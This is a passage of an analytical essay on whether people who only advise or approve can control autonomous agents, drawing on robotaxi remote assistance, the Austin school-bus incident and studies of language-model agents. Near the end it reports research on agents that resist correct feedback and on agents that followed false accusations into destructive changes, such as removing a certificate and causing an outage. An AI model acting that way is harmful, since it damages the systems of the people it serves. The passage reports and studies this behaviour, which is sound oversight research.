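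The right to refuse can also help someone who is poorly informed. The manager in the basic model always approves because even a project that mainly suits the subordinate will not lose the manager money. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the likely projects would lose money, the manager can withhold approval until the subordinate provides verifiable evidence that rules out a loss. A user can similarly refuse an agent's code unless it comes with test results, although this helps only if the tests cover the failure that matters.

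### When checking costs more than it saves

Deferring can make sense even if the agent has exactly the same aims as the user and only makes honest mistakes. Suppose that 1% of an agent's actions are bad and that each bad action costs $500. Checking an action takes $5 worth of the user's time and catches 60% of the bad ones. (The numbers are invented, and how many errors real approvers catch is a separate question.) On average, a check saves:

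0.01 × 0.60 × $500 = $3

The check costs $5, so the user loses $2 by making it. A sensible user would approve every action without reading it, and the agent would then do what it would have done without an approver.

Checking is worthwhile only when the chance of a bad action, times the share of bad actions caught, times the cost of a bad action, is more than the cost of the check. The table shows how far each number would have to move, with the others held fixed, to change whether checking is worthwhile.

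| What changes | Value in the example | Checking pays if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that are bad | 1% | Above 1.67%, or 1 in 60 |
| Cost of a bad action | $500 | Above about $833 |
| Cost of a check | $5 | Below $3 |
| Share of bad actions caught | 60% | No value is high enough |

A perfect check would save $5 and cost $5, so the user would break even. Training users to catch more errors would not make checking worthwhile unless they also became faster, or errors were more common or more costly. The example also leaves out good actions that the user refuses by mistake, which would make checking even less worthwhile.

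As the agent improves, there is less reason to check it. If only 0.1% of its actions are bad, a check saves an average of 30 cents. An organisation whose agents take 100,000 actions a month would still have about 100 bad ones, which would cost it $50,000. But checking every action would cost $500,000 and save only $30,000.

The user's incentive to check also depends on their share of the losses from mistakes. In this example, if the user bears a tenth of the loss and an employer bears the rest, a check that takes $5 of the user's time saves the user only 30 cents. Making the user accountable for the whole loss raises that saving to $3, which is still not enough. A penalty of more than about $833 for each bad action would make checking worthwhile for the user, but each check would still use $5 of time to prevent $3 of losses.

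### Senator Markey's investigation

Outsiders cannot do this kind of calculation for robotaxis because they don't have the numbers. In February 2026, Senator Markey asked the seven companies how often their vehicles used remote assistance and in what proportion of sessions human input changed the vehicle's driving plan. In his letter to Waymo, he complained that companies had provided little information about how often staff must intervene, except where a few state laws required it (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

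None of the seven gave either figure. Interiano wrote that the frequency varies and that Aurora is confident in its approach. May Mobility argued that its rate changes continually and that the numbers could mislead because companies do not measure them in a standard way. Tesla did not answer the question, and Motional, Nuro and Zoox did not give the number of requests in their letters. Waymo said that disclosure would give competitors insight into its engineering progress. It does keep detailed records of requests by city and time of day, which it uses to plan staffing.

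The proportion of sessions that change the driving plan would be especially useful for judging how much control the assistants have, because the number of requests does not show how much a car depends on the answers. A car might make many requests and rarely change course as a result. The proportion would still not show whether the changes were improvements.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey put the companies' refusal to disclose first among the five findings of its 31 March report. Two others concerned Waymo, the only company with remote staff overseas and the only one where a substantial share of those staff lacked a US driving licence. The last two were that communication delays varied between companies and that the Austin incident cast doubt on the companies' assurances about dangerous advice.

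Waymo requires its staff in the Philippines to hold a Philippine driving licence and trains them on the road rules of the places where its cars drive. The assistant who made the mistake in Austin was in Michigan, so overseas staffing cannot explain it.

Green argues, as do Mitchell and colleagues, that human overseers have less influence than their role suggests. Markey's office instead argues that remote assistants "command significant power" over vehicles that companies promote as autonomous. Both could be right, because the academic criticism is mainly about people who approve a machine's proposals, while Markey's is about people who supply facts that a machine lacks.

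Markey also promised legislation that would set standards for where remote assistants work, what qualifications they need and how long communication delays can be, and would require companies to report more (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Only the reporting requirements could show how much the advice affects the vehicles.

### Deference and rare intervention

Defenders of advice-only oversight can accept much of this criticism and still deny that deferring to the agent is a failure. If an agent is right more often than its overseer, deferring will usually produce better results. Green accepts a version of this argument. Where an algorithm is trustworthy and decisions need little discretion, he would let the algorithm make most or all of them, and he warns that too much human involvement could make them worse.

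This is a good argument for letting a reliable agent decide, but it does not show that the person approving its decisions has any control. It also means that a company should defend such an agent with evidence of the agent's performance, as Waymo does when it cites its crash record. A software company that answers worries about its agent by saying that users approve each action is relying on the approvals instead, so it needs evidence that they work.

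Some people also expect users to learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions partway through a longer plan. They add that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects. The comparison is weak for long tasks but more reasonable for short ones in which the user can easily see and undo what the agent did.

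A person who rarely intervenes can still prevent a lot of harm. Suppose the agent in the earlier example takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are bad. The user can see that 100 of the actions are risky, perhaps because they delete files or send money, and those 100 include 9 of the 10 bad ones. Checking only the risky actions costs $500 and saves $2,700 on average, while checking all 1,000 costs $5,000 and saves $3,000. The user therefore does much better by checking only the risky actions and approving the other 90% without reading them.

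Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement called contingent delegation. The subordinate can start a project without approval, and the manager reviews it afterwards and reverses it only if the benefits of doing so outweigh the drawbacks. They add that a manager can encourage initiative by developing a reputation for intervening only in important matters. Contingent delegation requires the power to stop or reverse the work, which an adviser may not have.

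Even Bainbridge concluded that people can be "impressive problem solvers" when they are not under time pressure. An assistant helping a robotaxi that has stopped safely can have more time than an operator in a plant emergency, if the company does not push its assistants to answer quickly. Waymo measures its assistants on handling time as well as correctness.

Rare intervention works only if someone or something can pick out the cases that need a person's attention and the person then judges them correctly. The car in Austin picked out such a case, but its assistant misjudged it.

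## The view that it depends on conditions

Some researchers hold that a person who only gives advice can control an agent under certain conditions. Philosophers at Delft University of Technology have proposed conditions for the whole system, which includes the machine, the people around it and the rules they follow. Researchers in computer science, philosophy, psychology and law at several German institutions have proposed conditions for the individual overseer, and an arrangement can meet one set of conditions without meeting the other.

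### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Many states and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control over lethal force, but they had no detailed theory of it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply one that would also apply to driverless cars.

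They started from a theory of when people are responsible for their actions. In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that a person is responsible for an action only if the process leading to it meets two conditions. First, the process must respond to reasons, meaning that in a wide enough range of circumstances, a person with a strong reason to act differently would recognise that reason and act on it. Someone with agoraphobia may fail this condition if they see a strong reason to go outside and help a stranger but are unable to do it. Second, the process must be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin still owns the decision, because they knowingly relied on chance.

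Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and they adapt both conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is what the system would do if those reasons or facts were different. They give the example of an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, so good results are not enough to establish tracking. Waymo's crash record covers far more varied circumstances than a set of photographs, but it is still weak evidence about how the cars handle rare circumstances.

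In Austin, the relevant reason was to protect the pupils getting on the bus, and the system included the assistant as well as the car. To track that reason, the car had to wait until the stop arms had folded in. It left too early, so the system failed on that occasion. One failure doesn't show that the whole service is out of control, because the theory only requires the system to be reliable enough for its purpose.

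The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, in which the driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

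The tracing condition requires the same person to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets this condition, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A robotaxi company could have the same problem if its engineers knew which scenes the car misreads, but the assistants who felt responsible for their answers did not.

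A company cannot close a responsibility gap just by naming someone responsible. According to Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, tracing an outcome to a responsible person requires that person to have suitable training and a technically feasible way to act on the responsibility. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the idea to software and warns that giving someone responsibility while control stays elsewhere "preserves the gap by design", though it acknowledges that it has no strong evidence for its advice.

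Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that users have a duty to check, before relying on a system, whether it will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy. Someone about to start a coding agent, for example, might need to find out which commands it will run without asking for approval.

### A driver without control and a controller who never drives

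On this theory, a person at the controls may still not be in control. *Meaningful human control as reason‑responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) discusses a fatal 2016 crash involving a Tesla on Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to stay alert. The car's sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road, and the driver did not intervene. If he had braked in time, the car would have stopped.

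Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish proximal reasons, such as an intention to brake now, from distal ones, such as a plan to get home safely. The Tesla responded reliably to the driver's proximal reasons because it followed his steering and pedal inputs. It did not respond reliably to his plan to arrive safely, because it failed to detect the lorry and was not designed to detect that he was unready to take over and respond by pulling into the emergency lane. It was also doubtful that the tracing condition was met, because the driver may have lacked training and the name "Autopilot" may have misled him about what the car could do.

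Conversely, people who never drive or supervise a car can have some control over it. If a robotaxi obeys traffic law and would behave differently under a different law, it is responding to the reasons of the legislators who wrote that law. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) likewise notes that tracking may involve no direct human action, because the will behind a system may be a designer's or a legislator's.

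Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can mean more human control. They sketch a car that follows a proximal reason only when it does not conflict with a more distal one. In one example, Lucy is driving home manually in thick fog when her car overrides her steering to avoid a wreck she hasn't seen. This serves her plan to get home safely. In another, John wants to drive past the same wreck, but his car locks him out of the controls and pulls over because the law requires him to help. John's car, which they do not recommend, illustrates that a system can be under human control without being under the control of the person inside it.

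This supports part of the robotaxi companies' case. A car that rejects an assistant's path because a cyclist is in the way may be under more human control than one that follows it, since the assistant did not want to hit the cyclist. But by the same reasoning, a car that rejects good advice may be under less human control.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to software agents. In its main example, the head of a research group has an agent that answers mail and schedules meetings. The agent handles dozens of items an hour, so approving each one would defeat its purpose. Instead, the head writes down in advance what the agent is for, what it may not do, which considerations matter and when it must ask. She later inspects what it did and revises these instructions.

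Suppose the agent declines a series of meetings, each for a sensible reason such as a full calendar. Over a week, most of the declined requests come from students asking for supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. Someone approving the refusals one at a time could accept every one and miss the pattern, whereas someone who only reviewed the week's refusals together could see it and change the instructions.

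Standing instructions give the head more influence than most advisers have. A remote assistant who answers one car's question and then returns to a pool, for example, cannot leave instructions for the next car. Baum and colleagues also concede that written instructions and inspection records can create an illusion of control if nobody uses them to change what the agent does.

### Could good design replace the overseer?

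If a system can track human reasons with nobody at the controls, it might not need an overseer. Kozlovski describes tracking as a form of the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to act on human values. A robotaxi that recognised every school bus, obeyed every traffic law and never needed help could satisfy the tracking condition without any assistants, but it seems odd to call this human control.

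Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that tracking, a system's responsiveness to reasons, is necessary but not sufficient for human control. The system's behaviour must also trace back to a person who understands it and accepts responsibility for it. They compare a system without such a person to someone who has been brainwashed, whose behaviour responds to someone else's reasons.

The reply shows that human control requires a human, but that human could be an engineer who never communicates with the car. A company could therefore have meaningful control over its robotaxis even if its assistants had none. Under the theory, advisers have a role only where they improve tracking. An assistant who can interpret a police officer's gesture helps a car that can't, but one who often misreads scenes makes the system worse. Kozlovski points out that reasons do not always favour a single option, so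 advice might also help a car choose when it has equally good reasons to wait behind a van or go round it.

Tracking may also fail to identify who is in control. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, distinguishes the reasons that move people from the reasons they actually have. Someone who wrongly believes it will rain is moved to take an umbrella, but the weather gives them no reason to. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track the reasons people actually have. On some moral theories, however, those reasons are the same for everyone. If everyone has the same reason to keep pupils safe, a car that responds to it is not tracking any particular person's reason, so tracking cannot show who controls the car.

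Baum and colleagues answer that many reasons come with a role. The head of the research group has a duty to supervise her students, so an agent that protects their meetings is tracking her reasons. They accept that this limits the theory to cases where someone holds such a role. The theory is harder to apply to a robotaxi, because the duty to stop for a school bus belongs to the driver, and the companies say that no person is driving.

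### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start with the individual overseer. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argue that a person oversees effectively if and only if that person meets four conditions.

The person needs *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch lacks it, and so does someone who has only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a reply that the system ignores by default.

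*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each intervention would do. The knowledge does not have to be perfect.

*Self-control* means being able to choose a course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion can undermine this, as can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

Finally, the person needs *fitting intentions*, meaning that they must want to reduce the risk while giving suitable weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues also require the other three conditions for moral responsibility, so their effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions.

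The table applies these conditions to the three kinds of advice-only input.

| Condition | Informing | Hinting | Approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Present if the agent lacks the fact and acts on the answer, but the person does not choose the action | Limited, because the agent can refuse; a hint that it always ignores is a pseudo-option | Strong over the proposed step if a refusal binds; absent for steps the agent takes without asking |
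| Epistemic access | Easiest to achieve, because the question may concern one visible fact, though the person may not know what the answer will lead to | Harder, because the person must judge both the scene and what the agent can safely do in it | Hardest on long tasks, because the person must foresee the effects of a step in work they have not followed |
| Self-control | Usually present, because the person answers requests instead of watching for trouble; fatigue can still weaken it | Similar, though a harder judgement needs attention for longer | At risk, because a long run of similar prompts wears down attention |
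| Fitting intentions | The person must care more about being right than about answering quickly | The person must prefer a safe path to one that gets the vehicle moving sooner | At risk, because the user wants the task finished but must be willing to hold it up |

An approver's conflict of interest resembles one that Sterz and colleagues describe in hiring, where a manager has to pick the best candidates and also guard against unfair recommendations. Making overseers explain themselves may not help, because if they have to file a report each time they overrule the system, they may stop overruling it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers cannot prevent bad intentions but can make good ones more likely by making the work satisfying.

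Weakness on one condition can also affect another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Compared with those who had a meaningful choice, those without one felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These perceptions do not show that the participants actually knew less. But an approver who thinks refusing is pointless has little reason to find out more.

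An overseer must meet all four conditions at once, so small weaknesses add up. Suppose each condition holds for 90% of requests. All four then hold for about 66% of requests if the failures are independent, and for 90% if they always occur together. The real figure is probably in between, since exhaustion, for example, can damage both knowledge and self-control.

The conditions also help diagnose a particular mistake. The assistant in Austin seems to have had causal power, since the car drove on after the answer. The error could have come from a poor view of the bus, a lapse of attention or a wish to answer quickly. A better camera would help only with the poor view.

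The conditions don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues leave this vague on purpose, because effectiveness is a matter of degree and different settings need different amounts of it. Two people could therefore accept all four conditions and still disagree about whether a Waymo assistant meets them.

### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement between the companies, their critics and those who hold the conditional view comes down to four factual questions.

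One condition is whether agents act on the advice they get. The companies say a refusal often shows that the vehicle's checks are working. Critics say that if an agent rarely changes course, its adviser has little control. On the conditional view, the number of refusals matters less than whether the agent accepts good advice and rejects bad advice, and whether different advice would have changed what it did.

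The three sides also disagree about how much an adviser outside the task can know. The companies expect a trained person to understand a scene well enough to answer a question about it. Critics doubt that someone who joins partway through, with seconds to decide, can do so reliably. People who hold the conditional view expect the adviser's reliability to depend on the question, the information on the screen and the time available.

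The dispute over approval prompts is about how many bad actions people catch. A company that presents the prompts as a safeguard assumes that users will refuse when they should, whereas critics expect them to approve actions without checking. If the conditional view is right, the share of bad actions users catch will depend on how many prompts they see and how well they know the work. To test this, researchers also need to measure how many good actions people refuse, because someone who refused everything would catch every bad one.

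Whether control requires the power to stop the agent depends on the setting, according to Sterz and colleagues. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that someone can disregard the ranking. A moving car is more like the factory robot. Robotaxi companies rely on the vehicle to reach a safe stop by itself, but an adviser who speaks only when asked cannot help if the vehicle fails to detect the danger. An agent that drafts reports for its user to read is more like the ranking tool.

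## Does the agent act on the advice it gets?

An adviser influences an agent to the extent that the adviser's message changes what the agent does. Measuring this requires rerunning the agent in the same situation with a different message and with no message. A log of the agent following advice is not enough, because the agent might have done the same thing without it. For example, if a coding agent was already about to run its tests, a user who tells it to run them does not change what it does.

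Advice that influences an agent can make the result worse, so evaluators also need to compare what the agent did with what it should have done. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) proposes measuring steerability, the average similarity between the path an agent takes after a user intervenes and the path the user intended. It finds that current coding agents support steerability only weakly. An agent that would have taken the intended path anyway also scores well, so the run without a message is still necessary.

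### The human's share of an outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use information theory to estimate how much of a joint system's behaviour comes from the person in it. They call the result "responsibility", but they mean causal responsibility, which is the person's contribution to what happens, rather than blame. The formula is:

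Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action the whole system takes. Y is everything on the machine's side, including what it sensed, what it concluded and which action it selected. H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Entropy measures unpredictability. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The fraction's denominator is how unpredictable the action is to someone who knows nothing about the case, and its numerator is how unpredictable the action remains to someone who knows everything on the machine's side. In the model, any remaining unpredictability must come from the human. A result of 0 means the machine's side determines the action, and a result of 1 means knowing the machine's side does not help predict it.

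Suppose a software agent recommends going ahead half the time and stopping the other half, and a user makes the final decision. If the user follows 90% of each kind of recommendation, the user's share is 47%. The share falls to 8% if the user follows 99% of each kind, and to zero if the user follows them all.

Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or harmless lookalikes and leaves the final decision to an operator. They prove that the operator's share falls as the machine gets better at telling the two apart and rises as the operator gets better at it. In their numerical example, the share is below 20% when the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, and close to zero when it is more than three times the operator's. The share is the same whether the operator must authorise each attack or can only abort it, because the modelled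 operator is perfectly rational and the model ignores time.

The operator's share is larger when the operator and the machine's designers disagree about the costs of errors. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the share is under 10% if their decision thresholds are similar, but 40–50% if the thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten. An operator who thinks the machine is set to attack too readily has a reason to overrule it even though it is more sensitive.

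The formula also applies to a robotaxi, with Z as the car's action and Y as the information the car has without the human assistant. The better the car's own sensing, the less the assistant's answer can add. But robotaxis mostly request help when their sensing leaves the situation uncertain, so the assistant could account for a tiny share of all the car's decisions but a large share of those it requests help with.

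The calculation is harder to apply to language models because Douer and Meyer assume the system has no internal random noise, which lets them credit all the remaining unpredictability to the human. A language model may act differently on two identical runs, and the formula would count that variation as the user's contribution. Running the agent several times with the same message would show how much of the variation comes from the agent itself.

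The measure also does not depend on whether the assistant's answers are right. An assistant who answered every question wrongly would have a share of 100% if the car always accepted the answers. The measure describes how a rational person with full knowledge of the machine would behave, so Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, treat it as an open question whether the model also predicts what real people do.

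### When a car should believe "No"

How often the agent acts on advice depends on how it weighs a message against its own evidence and against how much harm a mistake would cause. In an invented example, a car has stopped near a bus, and its sensors give an 80% chance that the bus is a school bus loading pupils. The car asks a remote assistant, who gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. The assistant says it is not a school bus loading pupils.

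A school bus is loading in 800 of 1,000 such scenes, and the assistant wrongly says "No" in 16 of those 800. It correctly says "No" in 196 of the other 200. The car therefore receives 212 "No" answers, and a bus is loading in 16 of those cases. A "No" lowers the chance that a bus is loading from 80% to about 7.5%.

Whether the car should now go depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose wrongly passing a loading bus is 10 times as bad as wrongly waiting behind an ordinary one. Going then has an expected loss of 0.075 × 10, or about 0.75, and waiting has an expected loss of about 0.92, so the car goes. If wrongly passing is 100 times as bad, going has an expected loss of about 7.5, so the car waits. The decision changes when wrongly passing is 12.25 times as bad as wrongly waiting.

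At a ratio of 10, the car waits if the assistant answers "Yes" and goes if it answers "No". At a ratio of 100, the car waits whatever the assistant says. (The responsibility formula then divides zero by zero, because the action never varies.) The assistant is equally accurate in both cases, so whoever set the ratio decided how much influence its advice had. In a real car, the ratio could be implicit in several thresholds or in the examples used to train the system, and may not exist as a single number set by an engineer.

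The car's own confidence matters as much as the ratio. The table keeps the assistant's error rate at 2%.

| Chance of a loading school bus, from the sensors | Chance after the assistant says "No" | The car should stay if wrongly passing is worse than wrongly waiting by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 49 |
| 80% | 7.5% | 12.25 |
| 95% | 28% | 2.6 |
| 99% | 67% | 0.5 |

A car that is 99% sure it should stay put should refuse advice to move, even if wrongly moving and wrongly staying are equally bad. But a car that sure would have little reason to ask for advice.

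The calculation depends on the 2% error rate being accurate. Assistants may be right 98% of the time overall but much less often in the scenes that confuse the car. If their true error rate in such scenes is 20%, the chance that a bus is loading after a "No" is 50%. A car that still uses 2% will calculate that chance as 7.5% and, at a ratio of 10, drive on.

Even if every number is correct, the optimal policy at a ratio of 10 sends the car past 16 loading buses in 1,000 scenes while avoiding 196 unnecessary waits. A designer who finds that unacceptable thinks the ratio should be higher. The car could still use advice at a higher ratio by asking two assistants. If they answer independently and both say "No", the chance of a loading bus falls to about 0.17%, which is low enough for the car to go even at a ratio of 100. Two people's answers about the same unclear image would not be fully independent,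 so the real gain would be smaller.

### East Oltorf Street

In the real case in Austin, the car also stopped near a bus, sent a query about it and received the answer "No", but the bus was loading pupils. This happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, on an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. According to the NTSB, the bus was in the right-hand westbound lane and the Waymo car was heading east in the left through lane.

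While the robotaxi was stopped, three vehicles passed the bus in the other westbound lane, between the bus and the robotaxi. After the robotaxi sent its question, another vehicle passed in the eastbound lane to its right. The assistant then gave the wrong answer, and when the robotaxi drove past the extended stop arms, the vehicle behind followed it. The video evidence includes footage from the bus's cameras, which were there to record drivers who ignore its stop arms.

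All seven companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice, but a failure in Austin showed that this is not guaranteed. Waymo made a weaker claim, that its driving system *can* reject a suggestion if it deems that appropriate. This claim is compatible with one failure, but also with a car that almost never rejects a suggestion.

The car had little to check the answer against, because it had asked for the fact it was missing. But it had some evidence of its own, since it had stopped. In terms of the invented example, it then acted like a car that gave the answer a lot of weight or underestimated how bad it would be to pass a school bus.

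Another possible explanation is that the car would have left anyway. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled its software because of a fault that could make its cars slow or stop for a school bus and then continue. If that fault was still present, the wrong answer may have made little or no difference. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. Replaying the car's recorded data with the answer "Yes", and again with no answer, would help show which explanation is right.

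### The recall and the regulator's query

The complaints that led to the recall did not involve remote assistance, as far as the public evidence shows. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an evaluation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus. Waymo updated its software on 17 November and said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools when pupils were arriving and leaving, and Waymo declined.

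*School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo dated 24 November, cites a letter from the district that listed 19 incidents, all before the wrong answer in January. On 10 December, Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall of 3,067 vehicles for the update it had already made. The incident on East Oltorf Street happened eight weeks after that update. Two days later, the district reported another incident, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

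On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said its software fix was complete, and that the agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the total count is hidden and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

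Investigators have described a wrong answer from an assistant in only one of these incidents, the one on 12 January. The others may have come from the software alone, from other wrong answers or from both. The query could settle this if investigators establish, for each incident, whether the car had contacted an assistant and what the assistant said. The two causes may also be connected. If a software fix makes cars stop and ask more often, it moves some of the risk from the software to the people who answer.

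### How fully language models take up corrections

Researchers can rerun a language model as often as they like, so the evidence about software agents is much better. The first question is whether these agents use good advice.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested whether models act on feedback under nearly ideal conditions. A model tried to solve a problem. If its answer was wrong, a second model explained the mistake without revealing the correct answer. The second model had that answer and, where one existed, a worked solution. The first model then tried again, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in view, for up to ten rounds. The tasks included competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, general knowledge and multiplication of five-digit numbers.

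The models improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared the models' accuracy with that of an ideal model that used all the feedback it received. After ten rounds, the best models were still 15–25% below the ideal model on the mathematics competition and 3–8% below it on the science questions. On multiple-choice questions, a model could in principle have found the right answer by elimination, but many kept returning to the same one or two wrong choices.

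Jiang and colleagues classified the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7, the strongest models tested, still made after ten rounds on four of the tasks. Between 63% and 100% of these errors, depending on the task and version, came from failing to use clear and accurate feedback. Better feedback did help. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the mathematics competition with detailed explanations, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

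Jiang and colleagues could not explain the resistance. It did not depend on how confident the model was, how familiar the subject was or how many steps the problem needed, and different models got stuck on different questions. Making the models discard answers they had already tried helped but did not close the gap. Some of these cases may not be resistance, since a model could accept a correction and still lack the skill to carry it out. The models date from early 2025 and newer ones are far more capable, so the measured gap is out of date.

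*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) measured the influence of feedback directly by having models revise flawed responses with and without it. On 1,000 naturalistic cases, feedback raised a large model's success rate from 70% to 89% and a small model's from 26% to 53%. The small model gained more, 27 points against 19, as Douer and Meyer's model would predict. This supports the idea that advice matters less as the machine improves, but the small model also had much more room to improve. Feedback eliminated about 63% of the large model's failures and only 36% of the small model's, so the large model depended on the advice less and made better use of it.

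### Messages in the middle of a task

An agent halfway through a task has to fit new advice into work it has already done. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Users Change Their Mind*, using 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. They rewrote each request so that it lacked something essential, contained a mistake or included an unwanted detail. About 60% of the way through the task, the user sent a message correcting the request. The researchers also ran each agent without the message and judged both runs by what the user finally wanted.

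The table gives the results when the message added a missing requirement.

| Model | Tasks completed without the message | Tasks completed with it | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 91 | 70 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 73 | 55 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 63 | 52 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 | 49 | 35 | 5 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 44 | 32 | 2 |
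| Mistral Large 3 | 14 | 36 | 27 | 5 |

For Opus, the message changed the outcome in 71 of 165 tasks, almost always for the better. This is strong evidence that a user who can only send messages may still control what an agent achieves. The weaker models in the table gained less, which is the opposite of the pattern in the feedback study. This is probably because finishing these tasks takes skill as well as information.

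Opus still failed 74 tasks after getting the message. Some may have been too hard for it, and the experiment does not separate those from tasks where it neglected the new requirement. When the message corrected a mistake in the request, most models almost never succeeded without it, and Opus succeeded more than half the time with it. When the message only withdrew a detail, the agents often succeeded without it, so the main benefit was finishing sooner.

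### Agents that follow bad suggestions

All the messages in those experiments were correct. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested incorrect ones. It added a plausible but wrong suggestion to each task in six existing benchmarks, such as "I think you need to update" a certain settings file when the fault was somewhere else. The suggestions were opinions rather than orders, and the original task and its correct solution stayed the same, so an agent could ignore the suggestion without penalty.

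Most agents lost a good deal. The table shows how far each model's score fell, as a percentage of its score without the suggestion.

| Model | Smallest fall on any benchmark | Largest fall on any benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.0% | 16.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 15.9% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | None (a gain of 2.4%) | 26.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.2% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.9% | 46.7% |

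The largest drop was on command-line tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. The models tended to lose more on benchmarks they were otherwise good at, so Wu and colleagues suggest that greater capability alone may not solve the problem. Telling agents to watch for misleading suggestions helped only partly.

One of the benchmarks simulates customer service, with a second model playing the customer. In the main test, the customer dropped a bad idea if the agent objected, but scores still fell by 11–37%. They fell further when the customer demanded a detailed explanation before approving a better solution, so the agent had to persuade the customer as well as notice the bad advice.

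These figures show that an agent able to check advice does not always check it. They do not measure how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. Real users are often right, whereas most of the suggestions here came from models that were given the correct solution and told to propose something plausible but wrong.

Sometimes an agent cannot check the advice it gets. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 365 tasks in which an agent starts with correct work and then receives a message that blames the work for a later problem. The evidence that would refute the message is on a system the agent cannot reach, so the right response is to leave the work alone and request that evidence.

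In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. The agent found no replacement certificate and recognised that removing this one would shut down secure connections, but it removed the certificate anyway and caused an outage. Across 14 models, false accusations like this one led to damage in up to 60% of runs. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and make the harmful change. Stronger models often made it even after finding evidence that supported the existing work, so better reasoning about the advice did not always lead to a better action.

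Like the agents, the car in Austin received a claim it could not verify itself, although the car had requested the answer and the agents had not. The safe default was for the car to stay put and for the agents to leave the work alone, but each abandoned it because of one unsupported message. Mao and colleagues reduced the damage by 74% by adding a gate to the software around the model. The gate relied on signals from their own test, and a company might not have signals as good.

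### Two failures that one number hides

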